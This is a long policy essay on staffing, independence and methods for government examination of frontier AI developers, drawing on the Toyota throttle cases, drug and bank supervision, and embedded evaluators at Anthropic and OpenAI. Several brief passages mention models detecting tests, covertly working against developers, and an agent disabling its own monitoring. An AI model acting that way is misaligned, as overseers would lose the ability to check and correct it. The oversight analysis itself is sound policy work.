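The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, lacked the software specialists to investigate whether electronic faults were causing dangerous high-speed incidents in Toyota cars, so in 2010 it called in engineers from NASA. They checked more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code with programs that search for common errors, built mathematical models of parts of the system, and tested cars, some under strong electromagnetic radiation. After ten months, in February 2011, they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide enough to cause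 such incidents.

NASA's engineers cautioned that nobody could realistically prove such a complex system incapable of causing unintended acceleration, and that their failure to find proof that it had done so did not clear it. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful and announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

Another team examined Toyota's software for *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma lawsuit over a September 2007 crash in which a 2005 Camry failed to slow down as it left a highway. The crash injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs hired Michael Barr, an expert in software built into machines, whose team spent about 18 months on Toyota's code and read it in a guarded room without internet access.

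The software ran as a set of tasks, small programs that take turns on a processor. Barr testified in October 2013 that one flipped bit in the car's memory could stop the task that set the throttle, which could leave the throttle open. The same task contained several of the safeguards meant to catch such a failure. The software kept no lasting record of a stopped task, so an investigator would find no trace of one after a crash. Barr thought a software fault had more likely than not caused this crash. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota disagreed with the verdict but settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

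### Why the experts disagreed

The two teams' findings conflict less than the headlines suggested. NASA looked for a fault that would explain a pattern of reports and did not find one. Barr argued that a fault was possible and was the most likely explanation for a single crash, which is enough in an American civil trial. Neither team could show what the software in Bookout's car had done.

The two teams also started from different assumptions. Barr testified that NASA wrongly believed the 2005 Camry's main memory had hardware that corrects flipped bits. An engineer who believed this would reasonably spend little time on flipped bits. To measure code quality, NASA checked the software against 35 rules from a coding standard for cars and counted about 7,000 violations, while Barr checked it against all of a later edition and counted more than 80,000. Both counts suggest careless programming,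 but an examiner couldn't tell from either one whether a car will speed up by itself.

Therefore, access to the code could not guarantee agreement, and some of the disagreement was avoidable. An examiner can probably determine whether a memory chip corrects errors in an afternoon, using the chip's data sheet. After reaching a conclusion, an examiner should identify the single premise that would overturn it if false, and check that premise independently of the company.

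NHTSA could also reduce the danger without settling the argument. A brake override cuts engine power when both pedals are down, so it helps if the accelerator is trapped or sticking. It can also help against faulty software, provided it does not run in the task that has failed. Toyota began adding overrides to its new cars around 2010. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly require a way to shut off a misbehaving agent without its cooperation, whatever caused the misbehaviour.

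In 2014 Toyota admitted that it had misled consumers about the floor mats and pedals, and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. This was the clearest wrongdoing in the affair, and prosecutors could establish it from the company's statements and internal records, without examining code.

### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

A developer might object that examiners don't need to understand mechanisms, since drug regulators approve medicines without knowing how they work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970, and its official label still describes the mechanism as unknown.

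The objection is right that good evidence about behaviour can justify a decision. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a large difference between the groups is evidence that the drug caused it, even if nobody knows how the drug works. The FDA has companies state the main outcome of a trial before they see the results, and its staff do their own analysis of the individual patient data. A supervisor of AI developers could copy both practices to make selective reporting harder.

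But AI models differ from drugs in four ways. A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Attackers search for ways to make it harmful. Its developer may change it every month, while a drug such as lithium stays the same. And every copy of a model has the same flaw, which may hurt people who never used it, whereas a drug mostly harms the people who take it, one at a time.

Even with medicines, trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has a 74% chance of producing no cases. Regulators accept this partly because they can keep monitoring a drug and stop its sale later. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, because of the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Relying on later correction makes much less sense when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

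Drug regulators use a drug's mechanism when they know it, especially to predict effects that trials did not cover. Terfenadine, an allergy drug, was safe for most people but could fatally disturb the heartbeat of patients who took certain other medicines. Once researchers knew which liver enzyme broke terfenadine down, they could identify other drugs that block the enzyme and warn against each combination before anyone died of it. A developer that connects a tested model to a new tool faces a similar problem, but it usually knows of no comparable mechanism that would let it predict the result, so it has to test the combination.

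The comparison therefore supports using behavioural evidence to approve a model for a limited use where failures are visible and reversible, but it gives little support to the claim that a model is safe with any tool and any user.

### What to explain, test and record

An examiner's judgement meets a reasonable standard if another competent examiner could read the file, follow the reasoning, and pinpoint any disagreement. An examiner who meets this standard may still miss a flaw. The agency should not treat this as negligence if nobody could have found the flaw with the access and time available.

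For every claim on which the decision depends, the developer should state the version of the model, the conditions of use, the evidence, and the result that would have proved the claim wrong. The developer does not have to explain how the whole model works. But if the developer's argument relies on how part of the model works, for example to show that the model cannot recognise a test, the developer should explain that part and let the examiner see the effect of altering it.

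The examiner should then repeat the tests whose results could reverse the decision, using some new questions and a pass mark fixed beforehand. To check a claim about management, the examiner should pick a past warning and follow it through the company's records to see who acted on it.

When no available test can settle a claim, the examiner should write "undetermined" instead of passing the model. The right response depends on the stakes. A doubtful claim about translation quality need not delay a release if the company monitors complaints. If it is unclear whether an agent would disable its own monitoring, the developer should have to show that its containment would hold even if the agent did.

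Finally, the examiner should record how confident they are, where colleagues disagreed, and which changes would require a new review, such as further training or access to a new tool. They should also list the claims they accepted without checking. If the file on the 2005 Camry had noted that nobody had checked whether the memory corrected flipped bits, the next engineer would have known where to start.

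## Staff, pay and independence

The American road-safety regulator had too few software specialists to examine Toyota's throttle, so it borrowed some from NASA. Financial regulators have similar shortages. Central Banking's *'Black box' models present challenges* reports John Schindler, a Federal Reserve official, as saying that most regulators could make a firm hand over its models' code but that few had the resources to read it line by line.

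### The skills an examination needs

If a developer claims that its new model cannot help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, an agency needs people with several kinds of training to check the claim. Article 70(3) of the AI Act lists the expertise that national authorities must have, but the list includes only some of these kinds of training.

| Skill | What the specialist does in this examination | Is it in Article 70(3)? |
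|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Fine-tunes the model to see whether the developer has only suppressed the knowledge | Yes |
| Test design | Sets the pass mark, the number of trials and the comparison group | No |
| Security | Looks for ways around the filters and checks who can copy the weights | Yes |
| Biology | Judges whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory | Only as "health and safety risks" |
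| Investigation | Compares the developer's claim with emails and interviews | No |
| Law | Words the information request and protects the developer's right to reply | Yes |
| Operations | Keeps track of deadlines, model versions and evidence | No |

These specialists depend on one another. A biologist can see that a model's well-written instructions omit the crucial step, but may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter removed it. A machine-learning engineer can find out, but might mistake the incomplete instructions for a working recipe.

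The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes a similar mix of staff. It invites applications from ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in AI chips and in forecasting, and from operations staff who will flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines. Lawyers join the same case teams as engineers. The Commission's *Make a difference* (2026) asks the lawyers for two or three years of relevant experience, including hands-on work on compliance or investigations. They may have gained this experience at an authority or by advising companies.

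Article 70(3) also requires expertise in personal data protection, fundamental rights and technical standards. Each authority must have enough staff with the required expertise "permanently available", and its government must review the requirement every year. The list makes sense for national authorities, which mostly supervise products such as hiring software, but an authority could satisfy all of it without employing anyone who has designed an experiment.

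Many governments have been slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission which body would act as their single contact point, 高 reports, citing the European Parliament's think tank. The deadline was 2 August 2025. The figure is only a rough guide to how many authorities can do the work, since a country may have trained staff but no registered contact point, or a contact point with very few staff. The EU has since postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, which gives the authorities more time to recruit.

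### The AI Office

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people five days before the office gained its enforcement powers. Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New York Times also reported a figure of about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The three figures probably describe the same unit, and may differ because of new arrivals or who was counted as staff.

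The EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies as of 31 July, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* had earlier described a plan to hire 53. The Commission also expects to offer about 40 contract posts during 2027 if the budget allows. These figures may overlap, so adding them together would probably overstate the growth.

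Outsiders have asked for many more staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people implementing the Act when, by his count, about 30 were.

The office also took a long time to fill its senior posts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that its AI safety unit had no head for about 18 months, until December 2025. The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser inside the EU institutions and found no one suitable, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. The job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025) says the adviser must keep the office's work on general-purpose models rigorous, especially its testing.

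The post of lead scientific adviser finally went to Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control, as enforcement was beginning (the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). His research on verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random is close to the problem of testing a language model. But by then the AI Office had designed much of its enforcement procedure without a lead adviser.

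### Pay in Brussels, London and Washington

The British institute has grown faster than the AI Office, although it has no law to enforce.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140 in 2026 | About 250 in August 2025 |
| Specialists | About 40 in the AI safety unit | About 90 technical staff |
| Starting budget | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Advertised pay | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | About £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff |
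| Nationality | EU citizens only | Almost any, for many technical posts |
| Power to demand a model | Yes | No |

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the source for most of these figures, reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, over eight times the top salary the AI Office advertised. Some candidates also took other jobs while waiting months for the Commission to process their applications. At least two AI Office employees moved to the British institute in 2025, so the office can lose people to other governments as well as to industry.

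CAISI began with far less money. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would employ 40 people for a year and leave nothing for computing. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, so an experienced engineer who leaves a leading developer for CAISI would usually take a very large pay cut.

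### Bank-sized teams for AI developers

Bank supervision gives a rough idea of how many examiners continuous oversight would need. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American banking groups. The same teams for the five developers that had agreements with CAISI by May 2026 would take 75 to 100 examiners:

5 × 15 = 75 and 5 × 20 = 100

If the AI Office's 36 evaluators worked only on these developers, there would be about seven for each. But the office wrote to more than 30 companies in August and September 2026.

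The estimate may be too high. A big bank operates in dozens of countries through hundreds of subsidiaries, while an AI developer usually has a few families of models and one main way of training them. The mandate might also be narrower. An agency concerned only with catastrophic risks would have no reason to examine how a developer sets its prices. One biologist could also examine several developers' models in a year.

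Bank examiners use standard reports and widely accepted measures of risk, whereas AI examiners often have to build their own tests. The Federal Reserve's teams can call on specialists elsewhere in the organisation, and other officials monitor the same banks. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 from the OCC worked inside JPMorgan Chase. The Federal Reserve's number is larger than its usual team size, perhaps because it includes specialists.

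Those 110 examiners did not prevent the "London Whale" affair that year, in which one JPMorgan unit lost about $6 billion on complex trades. According to the same report, neither agency had put anyone in that unit's offices. An AI agency could make a similar mistake if its examiners spent all their time on a developer's public models while the developer used its most capable model internally.

### The European Central Bank's review of bank models

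Bank supervisors have already examined proprietary models on a large scale. A bank must fund part of its business with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The riskier its loans, the more capital it needs. A large bank can use its own models to estimate those risks if its supervisor gives permission. Banks have a reason to build optimistic models, because lower risk estimates reduce the capital they need.

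From 2016 to 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) checked these models in its Targeted Review of Internal Models. Teams of ECB staff, national supervisors and outside consultants carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They found more than 5,000 deficiencies, an average of at least 25 per investigation. Some deficiencies were in the data or the statistics, and others were in how banks checked their own models.

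In the review, the ECB imposed corrections and limits that increased the banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need, by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models reviewed. At the basic international minimum of 8%, the banks needed about €22 billion more capital. They could generally keep using their models if they fixed the problems.

Few of the examiners had to know more about a model than its designers did. The ECB first published a guide to how it interpreted the rules, so that teams in Madrid and Frankfurt would apply the same standard. It also compared results across banks. If two banks lend to similar customers and one reports half the risk, an examiner can ask why before finding an error. An AI agency could compare developers the same way, for instance by asking why one found dangerous biology knowledge in its model when another, with a similar model, did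 not.

But bank models are much easier to check than AI models. An examiner can compare the predicted number of unpaid loans with what happened over many years, while there is no long record of catastrophes caused by AI. The law also helped the ECB, because a bank that failed to justify its model could lose permission to use it. The project took about five years, which would be far too slow for AI.

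The ECB's approach suggests another way to estimate staff, based on investigations instead of permanent teams. If an agency carried out four investigations a year at each of five developers, and each took five people ten weeks, it would need 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 person-weeks a year, or about 23 people working 44 weeks each. These numbers are invented and leave out managers, lawyers and routine reading, but they show that a unit of 36 could do serious work if it chose a few questions carefully, though it could not also follow every developer continuously.

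### Special pay scales and fees

A separate pay scale is the most direct way to compete for specialists. Congress exempted the federal bank regulators from the ordinary government pay scale in 1989 and did the same for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2002. The SEC had lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000, and departures fell after the change. Higher pay probably helped, but the technology boom had also just ended, so there were fewer well-paid jobs to leave for.

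The British institute's record supports this. Less than three months after it was founded, it had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI developers, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. It also recruited with less bureaucracy and from more countries than the AI Office, so pay does not fully explain its success. The AI Office could probably gain a lot by making offers within a few weeks, which would cost much less than matching developers' salaries.

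Even if examiners were paid generously, their cost would be small compared with the revenue of the industry they supervise. A hundred examiners at €500,000 each, including overheads, would cost €50 million a year, slightly more than the AI Office's starting budget. Christoph's estimate of Alphabet's maximum fine implies that the company's turnover exceeds €300 billion, so €50 million would be less than 0.02% of it.

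Governments could fund supervision by charging AI developers fees. The European Central Bank collects more than €600 million a year from the banks it supervises, and the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also runs on fees instead of money from Congress. Fees protect an agency from politicians who would cut its budget to weaken it.

Fees can also make an agency dependent on the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could partly choose their regulator through the type of licence they held. A Senate inquiry found that one bank, Washington Mutual, provided at least 12% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's income. The office was lenient with the bank, which failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. If five AI developers paid equal shares, each would provide 20% of the agency's fee income. The law should therefore fix the fee and prevent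 developers from avoiding it by moving to another regulator.

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for their supervision. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, but the court gave the Commission up to a year to correct this. A cap based on profit would also suit AI badly, since a developer that spent heavily and made a loss would pay nothing. The AI Act has no similar fee for developers of general-purpose models.

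### Borrowed experts, shared teams and AI tools

A secondment lets an agency borrow an employee from another organisation for a fixed period. NASA's work on Toyota's throttle shows that this can provide rare skills quickly, but borrowed engineers take much of what they have learned with them when they leave. An agency can keep more of that knowledge by pairing each engineer with a permanent examiner. Staff seconded from AI developers would bring more up-to-date knowledge, but they would return to companies that compete with the ones under examination, so borrowing from universities and other public bodies is safer.

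Authorities can share scarce specialists. The ECB supervises each large bank with a joint team of its own staff and national supervisors, so a small country does not have to find every kind of expert itself. Under the AI Act, national authorities can call on the Commission's scientific panel, though they may have to pay for its help.

Cooperation between governments is harder. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI Office and the British institute have overlapping mandates, and considers where they should work together and where they should stay separate. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if it has a confidentiality agreement with them. The British institute is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether it would qualify. The two bodies could still share test methods, software and training without disclosing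 any company's secrets.

AI tools and ordinary software can save examiners a lot of time on well-defined tasks, such as Contag and colleagues' search for cheating code in engine software. In finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body, uses algorithms to screen reports of all trades in American securities markets for signs of manipulation. This works because the reports are highly standardised. The British institute has published Inspect, a free program that lets an examiner write a test once and run it on many models.

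The evidence is weaker for tasks that need judgement, as Baig and colleagues' experiment showed. An agency could let a model search two million emails for references to a failed test, then have a person read the results. The agency could measure how much the model misses by hiding 50 known examples among the emails. If the model found 45, it would probably miss about a tenth of similar messages, but the agency would still not know how it performed on messages unlike the examples.

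An agency's best tools may come from the companies it examines. If it used a developer's model to search that developer's files, it would depend on the product it was checking. It could instead use a rival's model or one with public weights, running on the agency's own computers or the developer's isolated ones. Running a second model from another company would also expose some errors.

### Capture through jobs

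Regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the companies it oversees, can happen without bribery. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to antagonize it. The temptation is unusually strong in AI, where the new job might pay eight times the examiner's salary.

Research on other industries gives mixed evidence on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes regulators lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2014 study by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks often hire former regulators for their understanding of demanding rules rather than to reward leniency.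 An examiner can therefore improve their job prospects either by being lenient or by being very good at finding problems.

The AI Office's contracts could make this temptation worse. The new staff will start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. They therefore all know they will need another job, and the companies they supervise are among the most likely employers. Permanent posts for the examiners who lead investigations would reduce the pressure and keep their knowledge in the Office.

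People also move from AI developers to regulators. Transformer names senior staff at the AI Office and the British institute who came from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Such recruits know how developers work, which is hard to learn from outside, but some may still own shares in their former employer. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. An AI agency should have new recruits sell such shares, and should keep them off their former employer's cases for a time.

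### Capture through a shared outlook

Examiners may also adopt a company's point of view even if they don't hope to work there. They spend months with its staff, learn its vocabulary and rely on its explanations. In AI, many examiners will have studied or worked with the developers' researchers. If examiners and developers all think a certain test is the best available, they may not ask whether it is good enough to justify releasing the model.

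Close supervision increases this risk. Examiners need continuous contact with a company to understand it, and discretion to respond to what they find. They also keep much of their work secret, so outsiders are unlikely to notice if examiners become too deferential to the company. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges that supervisors hold real power, sometimes with limited accountability, but finds that they often use that power effectively.

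After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its supervision. His confidential 2009 report described a culture in which staff were too deferential to banks and afraid to contradict their superiors. Three years later Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to press the bank. The problem had apparently persisted even though the New York Fed had received Beim's recommendations. The New York Fed dismissed Segarra but denied doing so because of her findings about the bank, and the courts rejected her lawsuit.

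### Rotation, cooling-off periods and outside review

Rotation moves examiners to another company before they become too attached to one. Wills recommends rotating them at least every five years. At that rate, three or four people would leave a team of 15 to 20 each year, and their replacements would have to learn how the developer works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American nuclear safety agency, allows its resident inspectors up to seven years at one power plant.

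Rotation has not ended concerns about capture. The OCC moves the leaders of its large-bank teams after about five years, but in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the OCC could address the risk better. A new examiner looks at a company afresh but may still share the industry's outlook. In AI, rotation might also have to be more frequent, because five years covers many generations of models, but the team would then lose knowledge faster.

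A cooling-off period stops an examiner from joining a company immediately after supervising it. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for one year after they leave if they had lead responsibility for it for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. The ban does not cover junior examiners, or someone who moved to different work a year before leaving. The Federal Reserve extended its own restrictions to more staff in 2016. A company can still reward a lenient examiner with a job once the year is over.

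A longer ban would deter more deals but also more applicants. Few engineers would join an agency if they then had to spend three years away from the leading developers, because much of what they knew would be out of date by the end. The agency could instead impose a shorter ban and pay them while it lasted. If 15 of 100 examiners left each year and each received a full year's pay, the salary bill would rise by 15%, which is expensive but probably better than losing good candidates.

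The evidence for outside review is stronger. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The order of the examinations was set in advance, so differences between banks could not easily explain the gap. An agency may not know that it is lenient unless it compares its judgements with another agency's.

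AI supervisors could have a second team repeat one in ten examinations, without seeing the first team's conclusions until it had finished. The second team could come from another authority or, under the same duty of secrecy, from the European Commission's scientific panel. It should recheck some files in which the first team found nothing wrong, because an examiner who favours the developer would mostly err by overlooking problems. The supervisor could then publish how often the two teams disagreed, and how often the second was stricter, without revealing any developer's secrets.

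## Using outside evaluators

An agency that cannot hire enough examiners can use outside evaluators. The agency can appoint experts itself, a law can require developers to hire auditors, or developers can voluntarily give assessors access. Even if the same engineer ran the same tests, readers would have different reasons to trust the results under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the full findings | Who can suppress them |
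|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert appointed by an agency | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency, if it decides not to publish |
| Auditor required by law | Usually the company | Usually the company | The company, and the agency if the law says so | The company, unless the law makes the auditor report to someone else |
| Assessor admitted by choice | The company, by agreement with the assessor | Often the assessor's own donors, with computing from the company | The company and the assessor | The company can remove confidential evidence or end the arrangement |

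### Experts appointed by the Commission

Article 92(2) of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. They must meet the same criteria as members of its scientific panel, which include expertise in AI and independence from every AI provider.

Articles 3 and 4 of the European Commission's regulation on investigations set out how experts' independence is judged and maintained. The Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers contracts between the expert and any provider, going back at least 12 months before the evaluation, and any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. Each expert must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

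The Commission only has to take these factors into account, so a past contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. This flexibility matters because many of the people who know the most about advanced models have worked with developers. METR, for example, worked inside Anthropic until late October 2026, so the minimum look-back period would cover that work until late October 2027. The work would count even if METR were evaluating another company's model, because contracts with other providers count too. If the Commission applies the test strictly, it may have to rely on academics who have never handled a model of this size.

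Before appointing an expert, the Commission must also assess their information security, which the expert must maintain throughout the appointment. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

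A developer can object by sending "reasoned observations" that an expert does not meet the criteria, but it has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert's security lapses, or if the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The clause on observations cites the wrong paragraph of Article 3, which probably won't matter.) This demanding standard of proof should stop developers from using weak objections to delay an evaluation.

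The Commission normally finds experts through an open call. It can use the call to build a standing list of experts and then appoint people from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or use ordinary public procurement. A standing list would help most after an incident, when officials may need a specialist within days and a new call could take months.

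The experts work for the Commission, so a developer cannot redact what they tell officials. But neither article requires the Commission to publish the experts' findings. The public could therefore learn less from an expert with full legal backing than from an assessor the company invited.

### Audits required by law

Illinois has the first US state law that requires outside audits of AI developers. SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

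A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, better than it suits models. If a developer releases a new model every two months, each audit will be five or six models out of date by the next one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. They would also add reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated checks of anything that changes from day to day.

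The word "audit" can also describe very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much the auditor took on trust:

- At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
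- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception. Neither is feasible yet.

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An Illinois audit in 2028 could therefore be thorough by current standards and still miss carefully hidden fraud. Each audit report should state its AAL, so that nobody mistakes a check of the company's paperwork for an independent investigation.

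A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%.

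The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure than a model's safety. But if auditors misreport numbers that others can check, they would probably be at least as lenient when making judgements that nobody can check.

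Illinois could copy the central fund and random assignment. Random assignment would be difficult at first because so few organisations can audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest other safeguards, such as standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. The board inspects accounting firms' work and can bar a firm from auditing listed companies.

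A legislature also has to decide who receives the audit report. Brundage and colleagues would give company boards and executives the unredacted version, publish a summary, and send regulators the full report "in some cases". A supervisor should always get the full report, because otherwise officials would know that an audit had taken place but not what the auditor found.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

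An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has nearly the same access as its staff. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development and that tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The evaluators would see confidential safety information and publish their conclusions. This is what Pasquale calls qualified transparency, except that METR, a non-profit, takes the regulator's place.

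Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team and that the company cannot veto their risk analyses. Anthropic can still require redactions. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

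OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor and host | What they examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
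| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two public reports, which explain any limits on the work |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, where a model learns from rewards | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general terms |
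| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is unusually open about the terms of its pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. If the two sides disagree, it can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board,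 which will also receive the unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these terms. Apollo's main argument for embedding assessors is that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but the public will see results only for released models.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), or about 100 person-weeks if they all work full time. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI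 keep an engineer's description of a failure out of the report if the failure left no record. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, is a different case because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it should not count as outside oversight.

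Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of that promise. They are right about access, but OpenAI's terms have improved in a year. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its contracts at the time treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

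None of the fixed-term pilots provides the standing access a supervisor would have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

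### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The first major result of the new access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

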